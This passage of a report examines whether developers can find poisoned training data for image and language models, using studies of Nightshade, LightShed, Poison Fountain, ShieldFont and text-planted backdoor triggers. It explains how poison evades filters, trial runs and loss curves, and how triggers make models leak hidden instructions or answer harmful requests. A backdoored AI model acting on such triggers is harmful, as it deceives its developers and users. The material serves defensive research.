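The zero in the last row shows that LightShed recognises alterations it was trained on, but not all others. It had not been trained on enlarged random noise, and it reconstructed almost nothing. Such noise is not known to teach a model anything false, so the result does not show that effective poison could escape in the same way. The makers of a new protection tool can still expect some time to pass before anyone trains a detector on its output. Applying both existing tools to the same image, however, made detection easier.

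This type of detector also has little to detect when the poison is an ordinary part of the picture. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to add a company's logo to pictures unprompted. They blended the logo into training pictures and left the captions unchanged. Given a prompt for a backpack on a sunny hill, the trained model generated one with the logo on it. In a simpler demonstration, they trained a model on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then included the toy in its picture of "a cozy campfire scene".

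An inserted logo is hard to notice in any single picture, and the caption remains true. Jang and colleagues found their logos automatically by comparing parts of each picture with a reference image of the logo, which a developer wouldn't have. A developer might instead search for details that recur in unrelated pictures. None of the creator tools discussed so far inserts logos, but the method shows that even an excellent Nightshade detector covers only one form of image poisoning.

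### Finding 100,000 poisoned pictures among 600 million

Suppose creators get 100,000 poisoned pictures into a dataset of 600 million, the size of LAION-Aesthetic, so that one picture in 6,000 is poisoned. The table shows what happens if the developer discards everything a detector flags. The first row uses the results Shan and colleagues reported for both the high-loss filter and the alignment filter. The second uses LightShed's published error rates, and the last two assume that LightShed makes a few more mistakes on clean pictures.

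| Detector | Poisoned pictures caught | Poisoned pictures missed | Clean pictures discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% recall, 10% false positive rate | 47,000 | 53,000 | 59,990,000 | 0.08% |
| LightShed as published: 99.98% recall, no false positives | 99,980 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| LightShed, wrongly flagging 1 clean picture in 10,000 | 99,980 | 20 | 59,990 | 62% |
| LightShed, wrongly flagging 1 clean picture in 1,000 | 99,980 | 20 | 599,900 | 14% |

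With the older filters, the developer discards about 1,280 clean pictures for every poisoned one. Paying people to check the flagged pictures wouldn't help much, because Nightshade pictures look normal to them too. The 53,000 poisoned pictures that remain could still do damage. If they all targeted "dragon", they would far exceed the roughly 12,500 that the 2% rule suggests are needed.

Discarding clean pictures also undoes part of the filter's benefit. The filter removes 47% of the poisoned pictures and 10% of the clean ones, so the poisoned share of the dataset falls by only about 41%. The ratio of poisoned to clean pictures matters most in an attack on one concept, and there recall overstates the protection from a filter with many false positives.

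A detector that matched LightShed's published figures would nearly solve the problem, leaving only 20 poisoned pictures, too few to affect any but the rarest subjects. However, no experiment can establish that a false positive rate is exactly zero. If a detector wrongly flags none of n clean pictures, we can be 95% confident only that its true false positive rate is below about 3/n. After a perfect result on 10,000 clean pictures, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean discarding 180,000 clean pictures from this dataset.

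Losing even 600,000 clean pictures would matter little to the developer, since they make up only 0.1% of the data. It is less certain that recall would stay near 99.98% on pictures from the web, where sites shrink, crop and compress them and creators may use newer tools. Martin and colleagues write that LightShed copes with moderate editing of this kind. Heavier editing might hide an alteration from the detector, but it might also weaken the poison.

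A detector can score well overall but perform badly when false positives have to be rare. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes poisoning the pairs of pictures that developers use in post-training to teach an image generator what people prefer. One detector looked for pictures whose features were far from the norm. Given one poisoned and one clean example, it would rank the poisoned one as more suspicious about 81% of the time. But when the researchers limited the false positive rate to 1%, it caught only 6.4% of the poisoned examples. At that rate, a developer filtering 600 million pictures would still discard about 6 million clean ones.

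### Cleaning pictures without finding them first

A developer who cleans every picture doesn't need to know which ones are poisoned, so it no longer matters that poisoned pictures are rare. But cleaning also changes all the unpoisoned pictures and adds a processing step for each one.

Early results were disputed. A 2023 method called IMPRESS cleans a protected picture by altering it slightly so that an image generator's own encoder and decoder can reproduce it faithfully. Its creators reported that it weakened Glaze. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, reran the code and found that it had little effect except for famous historical artists whose work was already in the generator's training data. A generator that already knows Van Gogh's style can imitate it whether or not the cleaning has worked, so success with Van Gogh is weak evidence that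 the method would work on a living illustrator's pictures.

Cleaning has since become much simpler. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise the image". These models compress a picture to its most noticeable features, which tends to remove faint alterations, and then redraw it using what they have learned about clean pictures. The researchers used the same general approach on six protections without adapting the models to any of them.

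| Protection | Purpose | Measure | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Prevent manipulation of faces | Faces that an image generator could reconstruct | 0% | 77.8% |
| PRC | Watermark | Pictures with a detectable watermark | 100% | 25.8% |
| VINE | Watermark | Pictures with a detectable watermark | 100% | 87.8% |
| SIREN | Trace the use of pictures in training | Generated pictures traceable to protected ones | 100% | 1.6% |
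| Mist | Prevent imitation of a style | Generated pictures with the right artist among a classifier's top three guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| Tree-Ring | Watermark | Pictures with a detectable watermark | 100% | 68.1% |

VINE resisted best because it puts its watermark in coarse patterns, which editing models tend to preserve. But most of the watermark lay near the edges of the picture, so cropping away 0.7% of each picture reduced the detection rate to 6.6%.

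Neither Nightshade nor Glaze was among the six tools, and most of the six were not designed for poisoning. Mist is the most similar, since it also alters pixels to disrupt training. Its result in the table comes from only 19 pictures, all by Van Gogh, so the objection to IMPRESS applies here too. The objection is weaker in this case because the imitation almost always failed before cleaning, but the generator's earlier training on Van Gogh's work may still have helped. Martin and colleagues found that Nightshade changes coarse patterns as well as fine ones, which is another reason not to assume that these results apply to Nightshade.

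Pleimling and colleagues also compared their method with LightShed on pictures of cats protected with Mist. They cleaned the pictures in different ways and trained an image generator to draw new cats from each set. Volunteers preferred drawings based on unprotected pictures to those based on pictures cleaned by LightShed in more than 85% of comparisons. When judging how well the drawings showed a cat, they preferred the results of cleaning with GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, to those of LightShed and of an older method in at least 87% of comparisons.

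The researchers conclude that LightShed does not remove Mist effectively. Their study had only 15 participants in the first round and six in the second, and it found no significant difference between drawings based on unprotected pictures and those based on uncleaned Mist-protected pictures. LightShed's poor ratings may therefore partly reflect damage from the cleaning. In either case, LightShed did not produce good training pictures from Mist-protected ones, even though it detects Nightshade almost perfectly.

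Redrawing a picture can change its content. When GPT-4o removed a Tree-Ring watermark from a picture of a white tiger wearing a crown, it produced a slightly different tiger. That hardly matters to someone who wants another picture of a tiger, but the editing model may also replace an artist's handling of line and texture with its own, which matters more to a developer who wants a model to learn exactly those details.

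The makers of protection tools can try to design alterations that survive cleaning. Pleimling and colleagues tested this by adding their own cleaning step to the process UnGANable uses to create its alterations, so that each new version had to withstand it. They used 17 pictures whose original protection their cleaning had already defeated, and it defeated the new protection on 83% of them. A similar change to SIREN also failed, with cleaning reducing traceability from 99% to zero.

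### If detection leads to exclusion, has the artist won?

As Shan argued, artists also benefit if a developer filters out their Nightshade pictures, because the alteration has then worked as a "do-not-train" flag. Unlike robots.txt, this flag stays with a picture that is copied to another website. On this view, a perfect detector would help both sides, because the developer would get a clean dataset and the artist's pictures would not be used for training.

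The argument holds only if the developer discards the picture. LightShed's third step restores a flagged picture to something close to the original, which the developer can then train on. The technology doesn't make a developer stop after the second step, and one that has already ignored robots.txt may see no reason to. Foerster concluded in a University of Cambridge statement that "we must let creatives know that they are still at risk".

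Developers have a reason to respect Nightshade's flag as long as ignoring it could damage their models. Cheap, reliable cleaning would also remove that reason. Developers could then refuse the flag like any other request, and cleaning would be the only added cost of using unlicensed pictures.

An artist has to choose a protection before publishing a picture and can't improve it in copies that crawlers have already saved, but a developer can check those copies again with a newer detector before each training run. Developers' collections may still contain Nightshade pictures that no published method could reliably detect in 2023, and LightShed can now detect most of them.

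## Can poisoned text and code be found before training?

Developers can remove most gibberish from text before training, but fluent falsehoods and subtle bugs usually pass common filters. A detector can learn the patterns in Nightshade's pixel changes, but a false sentence has no comparable pattern because it uses the same ordinary words as a true one. Developers have to know the facts to find a falsehood, and they have to work out what a program should do to find a bug.

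### What ordinary filters check

Most open datasets of web text start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their builders then apply much the same steps, though not always in the same order:

1. An extraction program strips out menus, advertisements and page code and keeps the main text.
2. A small classifier estimates which language the text is in.
3. Rules of thumb discard pages that look wrong, for instance because they are very short, repeat themselves or contain too many symbols.
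4. A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles material that the builders consider good, such as Wikipedia or educational writing.
5. Deduplication removes pages that are nearly identical to others.

Filters for code similarly discard duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with overly long lines or too few letters and digits. All these steps exist to remove spam, clutter and broken text. They catch sabotage only when it looks like one of those, since no step checks whether a statement is true or a program works.

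### Text planted in web comments

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text a stranger posts in a website's comments would end up in a training set. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments on saved pages from Common Crawl with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset for language models.

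The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Of 100,000 crawled pages, about 3,400 would have comments, 2,440 would still contain the planted text after extraction, and 134 would reach the training set. The rules of thumb kept 28.8% of the 2,440 pages, and the language check kept 40.4% of those. The quality classifier then kept 47.1% of the pages that were left, and deduplication made no difference.

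At this rate, somebody would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments, into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. The true rate is probably lower, because the 3.4% includes sites that don't let just anyone post. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. Some of those sites may also block automated posts in ways a saved page doesn't show.

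The filters removed nearly all the planted text, but they also removed nearly all the ordinary comments. Pages with planted text passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their natural comments. As a poison detector, the filtering stage would therefore have a recall of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 92.8%.

The filters evaluate whole pages, so they usually keep or remove a short comment along with the article above it. Graf and colleagues also had a language model reword the planted text over several rounds, using feedback on which versions had passed. The reworded text did not survive significantly more often, which suggests that the rest of the page mattered more than the wording.

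The 3.4% doesn't apply to a creator who controls a whole page, because the creator doesn't need a comment form and extraction programs are designed to keep a page's main text. Whether the text passes the filters then depends on the creator's own writing. A well-written article with a few false statements should pass more than 5.5% of the time, and a page of gibberish less often. A crawler still has to visit the page.

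### How creators' text fares in public pipelines

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the output of tools that website owners use. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three people checked a sample of 322 for invented facts, misused programming functions and broken logic, and found at least one of these defects in 68% of the sample. One text reported on a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist.

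The researchers also generated gibberish pages with two crawler mazes, Nepenthes and Iocaine. Nepenthes produces short, plausible sequences of words that make no sense as a whole, while Iocaine produces little more than titles and links. The table shows how much of each kind of text passed the filters of three open datasets.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
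| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than unfiltered web pages did, mostly because it is in English and only 28% of the unfiltered pages were. Of the pages that passed the language check, 33% passed FineWeb's filters and 47% passed C4's.

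The low figures for Poison Fountain under FineWeb and DCLM-baseline are mostly due to a single rule, which accounted for 97% of the removals. The rule requires most words to contain a letter and doesn't check for errors. Poison Fountain mostly imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removed real documentation at an even higher rate. Of the 27 audited texts that FineWeb kept, 23 were defective.

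Measures of quality were no more help. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb documents, so it was more predictable to a language model than real web text. It also scored slightly higher on a classifier that rates educational value, at 1.21 against 1.14. DCLM-baseline's quality classifier, applied directly, passed 43% of the poison but only 11% of ordinary English pages.

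Perplexity filtering worked far better against gibberish. Only about 1% of Nepenthes pages passed a perplexity filter after the researchers removed the page code, which is highly predictable and had made the pages look more normal. But published pipelines often omit this filter, and their simpler rules are less dependable. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a blogger's homemade maze and varied only the page format, the share of its nonsense that passed FineWeb's filters ranged from 0% to 92%.

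Even a perplexity filter can miss a trigger if the rest of the document reads normally. Zhang and colleagues tested three published attacks, which plant triggers in film reviews, code and examples of chatbot answers. Under every set of filters, the survival rates of poisoned documents and their clean counterparts differed by less than seven percentage points. Inserting a rare word into film reviews, for instance, reduced their survival rate by 3.4 points under a perplexity filter and not at all under the three public pipelines.

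### Poison Fountain's nearly correct code

When Poison Fountain appeared, commenters in atomic128's forum thread *Poison Fountain* disagreed about whether developers would catch its output. One argued that basic statistics, such as how often sequences of words occur, would easily expose it. Another posted a sample, a Python program about satellites, and asked whether anyone could spot the errors at a glance. The program gave the Earth's radius as 7,381 km instead of 6,371 km and subtracted a satellite's altitude where it should have added it.

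Measurements by Zhang and colleagues support the second commenter. They ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the code documents they audited, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% after.

This test assumes the code ends up in public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers got their data. Poison Fountain normally serves its code through web pages, but a tool called Slopinator already puts poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub.

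A developer can discard everything from Poison Fountain's address, but website owners also serve its output from their own addresses. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for web forums, fetches the faulty material and serves it from the forum's domain. By default, these pages share a recognisable path, and the add-on lists them as off limits in robots.txt, so crawlers that obey the file won't collect them. If a developer's crawler ignored the file, the developer could still read it later and delete every page it excludes, though a forum's administrator can turn the listing off.

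Zhang and colleagues suggest using public announcements as a warning signal, since people often post about the sites where they run such tools. They used Reddit posts to identify eight addresses that served generated content, and Common Crawl had stored such content from three of them. A blocklist built from these posts would miss any owner who relays the material without telling anyone. Nobody has published an estimate of how much relayed poison a blocklist would catch.

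**Deduplication.** Poison Fountain generates new material for every request, and 98% of the 2,000 responses were unique. None of the defects that the checkers confirmed appeared twice, so searching for known errors doesn't find other ones. The passages that did recur were harmless, such as licence notices and real function names.

A developer might detect Poison Fountain by fetching the same address on two different days, since an ordinary page would usually return the same article and Poison Fountain would return a new document. Graf and colleagues propose a related check for comments, which compares successive crawls of a page and flags new user contributions. Neither check has a published test against Poison Fountain, and news pages and forums change often enough to cause false alarms.

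Simple automatic checks don't separate the faulty code from ordinary code. Nearly all of Poison Fountain's code (99.7%) follows the grammar of its programming language. Only 3.0% of it tries to load a component that the checker can't find, compared with 10.0% of the ordinary code in The Stack, a public dataset.

Running the program is a stronger test. The satellite sample would fail immediately, because it tries to find an angle whose sine is 7,381 ÷ 6,829, or about 1.08, and no sine is greater than 1. But if the wrong radius had been the only mistake, the program would have run normally and given the Earth's apparent radius as 68.5° instead of 67.0° for a satellite at 552 km. The developer would need a test with the right answer to catch that error.

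Clean code also crashes when the libraries, data or hardware it needs are missing, so a developer who discards everything that crashes will lose a lot of good code. No published study has measured how many of Poison Fountain's defects appear when the code runs, or how much clean code the same test would reject.

Other poisoned code can pass even a good test of the program's output. *Train in Vain* describes a way for owners of code datasets to insert short fragments into working programs. The fragments run but don't change what the program does, and they don't trigger warnings from code-checking software.

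Measuring perplexity line by line may expose some kinds of inserted code. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025) tested ways to detect dead code, which has no effect on a program's result. Measuring perplexity one word or symbol at a time largely missed it. Comparing whole lines with the rest of the file raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, by 0.14 to 0.19. This approach is less suited to finding a wrong constant or a minus sign in place of a plus, because such changes look much like the surrounding code.

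**Asking a language model.** Zhang and colleagues also used six language models to look for defects in the documents that people had checked. The best model matched the human verdict on 80% of them. Its published scores imply that it caught about 79% of the defective documents and wrongly flagged about 18% of the sound ones. All six were worse at detecting broken logic and misused functions, which requires reading the whole document, than at detecting invented names and facts.

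None of the six models was among the strongest available by late 2026, and a stronger one would probably do better at a higher cost per document. But even a model that identified every defect correctly would mostly flag ordinary programmers' buggy code rather than poison. A developer might be glad to lose some of that code. The model would also let through the roughly one-third of Poison Fountain's documents in which the checkers could find no defect, though these would presumably do little harm.

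### Comparing ShieldFont's two versions of a page

ShieldFont's decoy text seems easier to filter than Poison Fountain's. Its makers added decoys to passages that had passed a classifier that rates educational value, then ran the classifier again. Only about one in ten still passed, according to TechSpot. The decoys fit the grammar but make odd sentences. The makers acknowledge in their documentation, quoted by Fstoppers, that they "do not claim encoded text sails through quality gates".

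This is the only published test of ShieldFont against a training filter, and its makers ran it themselves. It covers a single classifier, and a pipeline that relies on rules about length, symbols and punctuation might keep much more of the text. Zhang and colleagues did not include ShieldFont in their study.

A developer can find the altered pages more directly by comparing the text recognised in a screenshot with the text in the source code, word by word, and flagging any page where too many words differ. If half the words in a 1,000-word article are content words (mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives) and ShieldFont replaces a quarter of those, about 125 words will differ. Text-recognition software that misreads 1% of words would add only about ten more differences.

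This gap should make shielded pages stand out, but nobody has published recall or false positive figures for the comparison. Pages that load text late or hide it in menus could cause false alarms. The main obstacle is that developers would have to render billions of pages, almost none of which use ShieldFont.

Checking which font a page loads would take less work. The font turns the decoys back into real words, so its file must contain the word pairs. Fstoppers reports that the makers extracted every pair from their own font file without an error. A developer could look for that file and reverse the substitutions, or render only the pages that use it. A modified font with a different word list would require a new search, but its file would also have to contain the word pairs.

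ShieldFont is therefore much easier to detect than an article whose author writes falsehoods, because the page contains evidence of the change. As with LightShed's cleaning of pictures, the technique that finds the altered page also recovers the text its owner wanted to withhold.

### Smaller datasets for post-training

Post-training datasets are small enough for more intensive checks, but a recent test of fine-tuning data gave poor results. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics questions. The poisoned examples were meant to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions. Each one asked for a question on some topic and gave an ordinary question as the answer, so it contained nothing false or harmful.

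The researchers tried three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and flag whatever differs most. They ran each detector on the requests, the answers, and both together. Five of these nine set-ups found none of the poisoned examples. The best caught 38.8% of them, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. A language model that judged each example's quality and safety caught only 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. If examples had been flagged at random, about 2% of them would have been poisoned.

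An anomaly detector finds only unusual examples, and these were ordinary questions on the right subject. But the poisoned requests all followed one template, "Please provide a question about", with a topic filled in. None of the tested methods searched for repeated wording, which might have found them. A person reading through the 5,140 examples in the dataset might also have noticed the pattern. The study shows that general-purpose detectors can fail badly on a small dataset, but a developer looking for a particular kind of manipulation could do better.

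### Rewriting the data instead of searching it

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. They planted four kinds of content in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted content | What had to survive | Pages where it survived |
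|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger phrase | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

If 250 documents containing a trigger and gibberish went through this paraphrasing, about three would keep both. That is far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a trigger in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. A paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning of a text, so false claims often survive. If 250 documents contained a false claim, about 163 would still contain it afterward. The harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, even though their triggers mostly disappeared.

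The surviving claims can affect a model. In another experiment, Graf and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on text in which 0.001% of the tokens came from such claims. The model favoured the promoted company or product in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model, although post-training removed most of this effect.

Rewriting protects a developer only if the rewritten pages replace the originals in training. It also requires running a language model over the whole dataset and may introduce errors into clean pages. Graf and colleagues did not test rewriting on faulty code or on ShieldFont's decoys.

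Gibberish is the easiest poison to remove, since a perplexity filter or a rewriting step can eliminate nearly all of it without any knowledge of the subject. Swapped words, like ShieldFont's, are harder to recognise from the text alone but easy to confirm from the displayed page. Plausible falsehoods and subtle bugs are the hardest to detect, because a developer needs a reliable source or a correct test to check them against. Other documents in the dataset can provide one for common subjects, but there may be almost nothing to check against for a little-known artist or a rarely used programming library. Those are also the subjects that a creator can corrupt with the fewest samples.

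## Can a trial run or the training curve reveal poisoned data?

A developer can detect some poison before paying for most of the final run, but mainly when the damage depends on what share of the data is poisoned. A small trial run keeps that share the same, so the damage can appear there if the developer has a clean baseline for comparison. The trial will almost certainly miss a few hundred documents that plant a trigger. During the final run, the loss curve reveals crude faults such as endlessly repeated text, and tests of checkpoints can reveal subtler ones. Checkpoint tests are most promising for image models, because a poisoned model produces pictures that are plainly wrong.

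### What a 1% sample contains

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The company's engineers compared settings and data mixtures in trial runs on 100 billion tokens each, about 1% of the 11 trillion used in the final run.

Suppose a corpus contains 250 documents that plant a trigger, and a developer picks 1% of all documents at random for a trial. The sample will contain 2.5 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is

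(1 − 0.01)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, or 8%

and the chance that it contains ten or more is about 1 in 4,000. Using a smaller model for the trial wouldn't help, since Souly and colleagues needed more than 100 documents at every size they tested. Even a trial on 40% of the corpus, which would hardly be cheap, would contain only about 100.

If a poison's effect depends on its ratio to clean pictures, a random sample of the data will have about the same ratio and so can reveal the effect. The table applies this to a trial run on 1% of the data. The figures for "dragon" and "alien" assume that poison equal to 2% of a concept's clean pictures is enough for the attack to work, as Shan and colleagues found on average.

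| Poison in the full dataset | Expected in a 1% trial | Would the trial show an effect? |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents with a trigger | 2.5 documents | No |
| Faulty programs making up 1% of all code | 1% of the code | Probably, if the damage is large enough to measure |
| 12,500 pictures against "dragon", among 624,000 clean ones | 125 among 6,240 | Probably |
| 1,400 pictures against "alien", among 72,000 clean ones | 14 among 720 | Doubtful |

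The values in the last column are inferences, not trial results. They rest on the assumptions that the developer samples every source at random and that a small model reacts to a given share of poison much as a large one does. Halder and colleagues found that their models' sensitivity changed with size and as training progressed, which is a reason to doubt the second assumption. A trial is therefore better for detecting a harmful source than for predicting how much harm it will do in the final run.

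The sample must also contain enough poison for the model to learn the wrong pattern. It is therefore doubtful that a trial would reveal poisoning of "alien", and poisoning of rarer subjects would be even harder to detect. A little-known artist's name might not appear in the trial at all.

Developers can partly avoid the sampling problem by giving a doubtful source a larger share of the trial than of the final run. Hugging Face did this to judge new datasets, though not to look for poison. It took a checkpoint trained on about 7 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more. In one example, a new mathematics dataset made up 60% of the mixture. Clean material from other sources would dilute any poison in such a dataset much less than in the final run. If the whole dataset fitted into the trial, the trial model would see every document in it that contained a trigger and might learn the trigger,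 but the developer would still have to find out what the trigger was.

### A contaminated trial can look normal

Halder and colleagues could measure general damage because they trained a matching model on clean data for every poisoned one. To make the same comparison, a developer would have to pay for a second final training run and would need a clean dataset for it.

A trial is small enough that a developer can train a second model for comparison. Shan and colleagues trained an image generator from scratch on a million pictures in eight days on one graphics processor. Two such trials, one with a doubtful source and one without, would take 384 hours of processor time, or about 0.3% of the 150,000 hours reported for the first version of Stable Diffusion. The comparison works only if the second dataset is cleaner. If both datasets contain the same share of poison, the poison will degrade both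 models equally and the developer will see no difference.

For the final run itself, the usual substitute for a twin is a forecast from smaller runs. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the loss curves of models of different sizes follow the same shape after a simple rescaling. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended this to language models trained in a more practical way. They divided the loss at each point by the final loss:

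ℓ(t) = L(t) / L(1)

Here t is the fraction of training completed, so L(1) is the loss at the end. The rescaled curves matched when the models had the same number of training tokens per parameter, the same schedule for the size of their parameter updates, and the same setting for how long past updates influence the model. While a large run is still in progress, engineers can estimate its final loss, rescale its curve, and compare it with the curve from smaller runs. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, this comparison exposed a numerical fault well before the ordinary loss curve began to rise.

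The method could catch poison that arrives partway through training, for instance with a newly crawled batch of pages, because the curve would leave its expected path. It works much less well on poison that is present throughout. If the smaller runs used samples of the same contaminated corpus, their curves already include the damage. And if poison raises the loss by the same percentage from start to finish, dividing by the final loss cancels the increase.

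### Why poison barely moves the loss curve

The training loss is an average over huge batches of text, which leaves little trace of a single bad document. Take a batch of 2.1 million tokens, the size used for Pythia, and suppose that ordinary text has a loss of 2.5 per token. Tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 have a loss of about 12, the natural logarithm of 200,000. A poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Even if all of them were random, one document would raise the loss of the whole batch by only

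(1,680 ÷ 2,100,000) × (12.2 − 2.5) ≈ 0.008

which would be easy to mistake for the normal variation between batches. Engineers also smooth their curves. Averaging over 100 batches, as Bergsma and colleagues did, would shrink the bump to 0.00008.

Fluent poison may not raise the training loss. Text from Poison Fountain is slightly easier to predict than ordinary web text, so a model that trains on it could show a lower loss while learning false facts and broken code. To avoid being misled, a developer can measure the loss on clean text kept out of training, as Halder and colleagues did every 500 steps. But the poison may raise that loss only slightly, since a 1% rise in perplexity corresponds to a rise of about 0.01 in the loss.

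An experiment with far more poison supports this. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on 210 billion tokens. They altered 1.8% of the training data to run ten experiments at once, most of them not meant to do harm. One experiment used 235 million tokens to plant triggers, about 560 times as many tokens as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. The attack made the model repeat much more of its hidden instructions when a prompt contained the trigger. Yet the ten experiments together had little effect on the course of training or the model's overall performance, compared with the original.

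### What loss spikes have exposed

Loss curves reveal some kinds of bad data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes in a language model's loss to passages with almost no variety, such as one token repeated through an entire training sequence. It also describes 16 small dips in each phase of training. These came from identical chunks produced by some long documents, which landed at about the same place in each of the 16 parts of the dataset. The dips had no measurable effect on training, but they show that a loss curve can visibly change when many copies of the same text arrive together.

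Bad text does not reliably cause a spike, however. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), batches that caused spikes often contained long stretches of repeated phrases, but similar stretches appeared in batches that caused no trouble. The same stretch could cause a spike in one ordering of the data and none after the data was reshuffled. The developers began removing any document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more, and set the training program to ignore any such repetition that remained. This eliminated many of the spikes.

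A spike doesn't always lead to an investigation of the data. Bergsma and colleagues, citing Google's PaLM (2022) among others, note that engineers have to judge for themselves whether a run has recovered or needs to go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, describes a training program that automatically skips an update when the loss jumps and puts the data back into later batches at random. This protects the model from a bad combination of data and timing, but if poison had caused the spike, it would return in a later batch.

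Hugging Face found another source of spikes shortly after it began training SmolLM3. Its software read long documents from beginning to end, so one poor-quality code file could fill an entire batch. The engineers shuffled the data more thoroughly, and the curve became smooth. Shuffling is good practice, but it also spreads bad material so thinly that no single batch stands out. A website's poisoned pages would be easier to notice if the model trained on them all at once.

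None of these faults is known to have come from creators, and the text that caused them was far cruder than Poison Fountain's code or ShieldFont's decoys.

### Testing checkpoints of language models

One fault in SmolLM3's training did not show in the loss curve. About 1 trillion tokens into the final run, the loss was still falling and test scores were still rising. But Hugging Face also had scores from checkpoints of its previous model, SmolLM2. SmolLM3 scored worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point in training, even though it had 3 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion and a better mixture of data.

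A software bug caused the poor scores. The new model was too large for one graphics processor, so the engineers had split it across two, and the program gave both halves the same random seed. They confirmed this by training a smaller model with and without the split, found the bug within a day of noticing the problem, and restarted the run.

The earlier trial runs had the same bug, and their results looked reasonable because the engineers were comparing one faulty model with another. Poison spread evenly through a corpus could escape notice in the same way. Comparison with an older model trained on cleaner data could show that something was wrong, but it would not identify the cause. Hugging Face could go straight to checking the software because it had already tested its other changes, including the data. But a developer whose trials had all used contaminated data might wrongly rule the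 data out.

Developers can also try to fix poor scores without finding the cause. When SmolLM2 scored below its targets in mathematics and programming, Hugging Face built better datasets for both subjects and added them during training. A developer whose model had been harmed by Poison Fountain's faulty code might do the same, diluting the poison without learning that it was there.

Standard tests don't cover everything, so Hugging Face's staff also try out checkpoints by hand. During post-training, these manual checks exposed a data-processing error that had not shown up in the test scores. The error had deleted every system message (the instructions that set a chatbot's general behaviour) from the training examples.

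Neither scores nor casual conversation is likely to reveal a trigger. A trigger takes hold after a roughly fixed number of poison samples, so if it needs 250 and 500 are scattered evenly through the data, it should work by about halfway through training. A tester who knew the trigger phrase could catch it then and save the second half of the run, but the model would seem normal to anyone who didn't know the phrase.

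For a brief period, a tester may be able to find a backdoor by chance, without using the exact trigger. After five batches consisting entirely of poison samples, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon corrected most of these mistakes. Souly and colleagues point out that this makes poison seen early in a run harder to detect by the end.

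Even someone who knows the trigger phrase can't test some triggers during pretraining. If a trigger is meant to make a chatbot answer harmful requests, its effect is visible only when the model would otherwise refuse. A model in pretraining hasn't learned to refuse, so it will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. The difference appears only after safety training, when the developer has already paid for pretraining.

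### Testing an image model concept by concept

A developer can check an image model directly for Nightshade's damage, because any competent image classifier can recognise a cat in an image generated from a prompt for a dog.

Shan and colleagues used this kind of test to measure their attack. For each concept, they had the model generate 1,000 pictures from a simple prompt, such as "a photo of [object]". A classifier then chose the best match for each picture from a fixed list of objects or art styles. Clean models produced the right object or style more than 92% of the time. A developer could run the same test on every checkpoint and look for concepts whose scores have dropped.

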